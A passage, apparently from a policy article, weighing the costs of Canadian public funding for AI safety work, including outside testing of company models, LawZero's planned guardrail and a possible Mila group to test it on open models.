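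Safety researchers may need such models, because some dangerous behaviour may appear only in the most capable systems, and a laboratory that studies weaker ones could miss it. But governments could instead require companies to let outside researchers test their models, which would cost far less than building a rival. Those researchers might still see less than the company's own staff, for instance if the company didn't let them look inside the model or retrain it.

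Whether public money alone would be enough may depend on what LawZero builds. Its immediate goal is the guardrail, but Catherine Saine, its vice-president of development and operations, told Patriquin that it might eventually have a completely new model as an alternative to ChatGPT or Claude. The guardrail alone could plausibly cost less than $90 million a year, particularly if LawZero adapted an existing open model. A serious alternative to ChatGPT would probably use up the $300 million very quickly.

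Mila doesn't have to build either one. The large-model group could test whether LawZero's guardrail works on open models, for about 7% of the training laboratory's yearly cost. LawZero's funders have good reason to want this test because they are about to spend a great deal on the guardrail. Mila's close ties to LawZero would be a reason to put a second group in Toronto or Edmonton.
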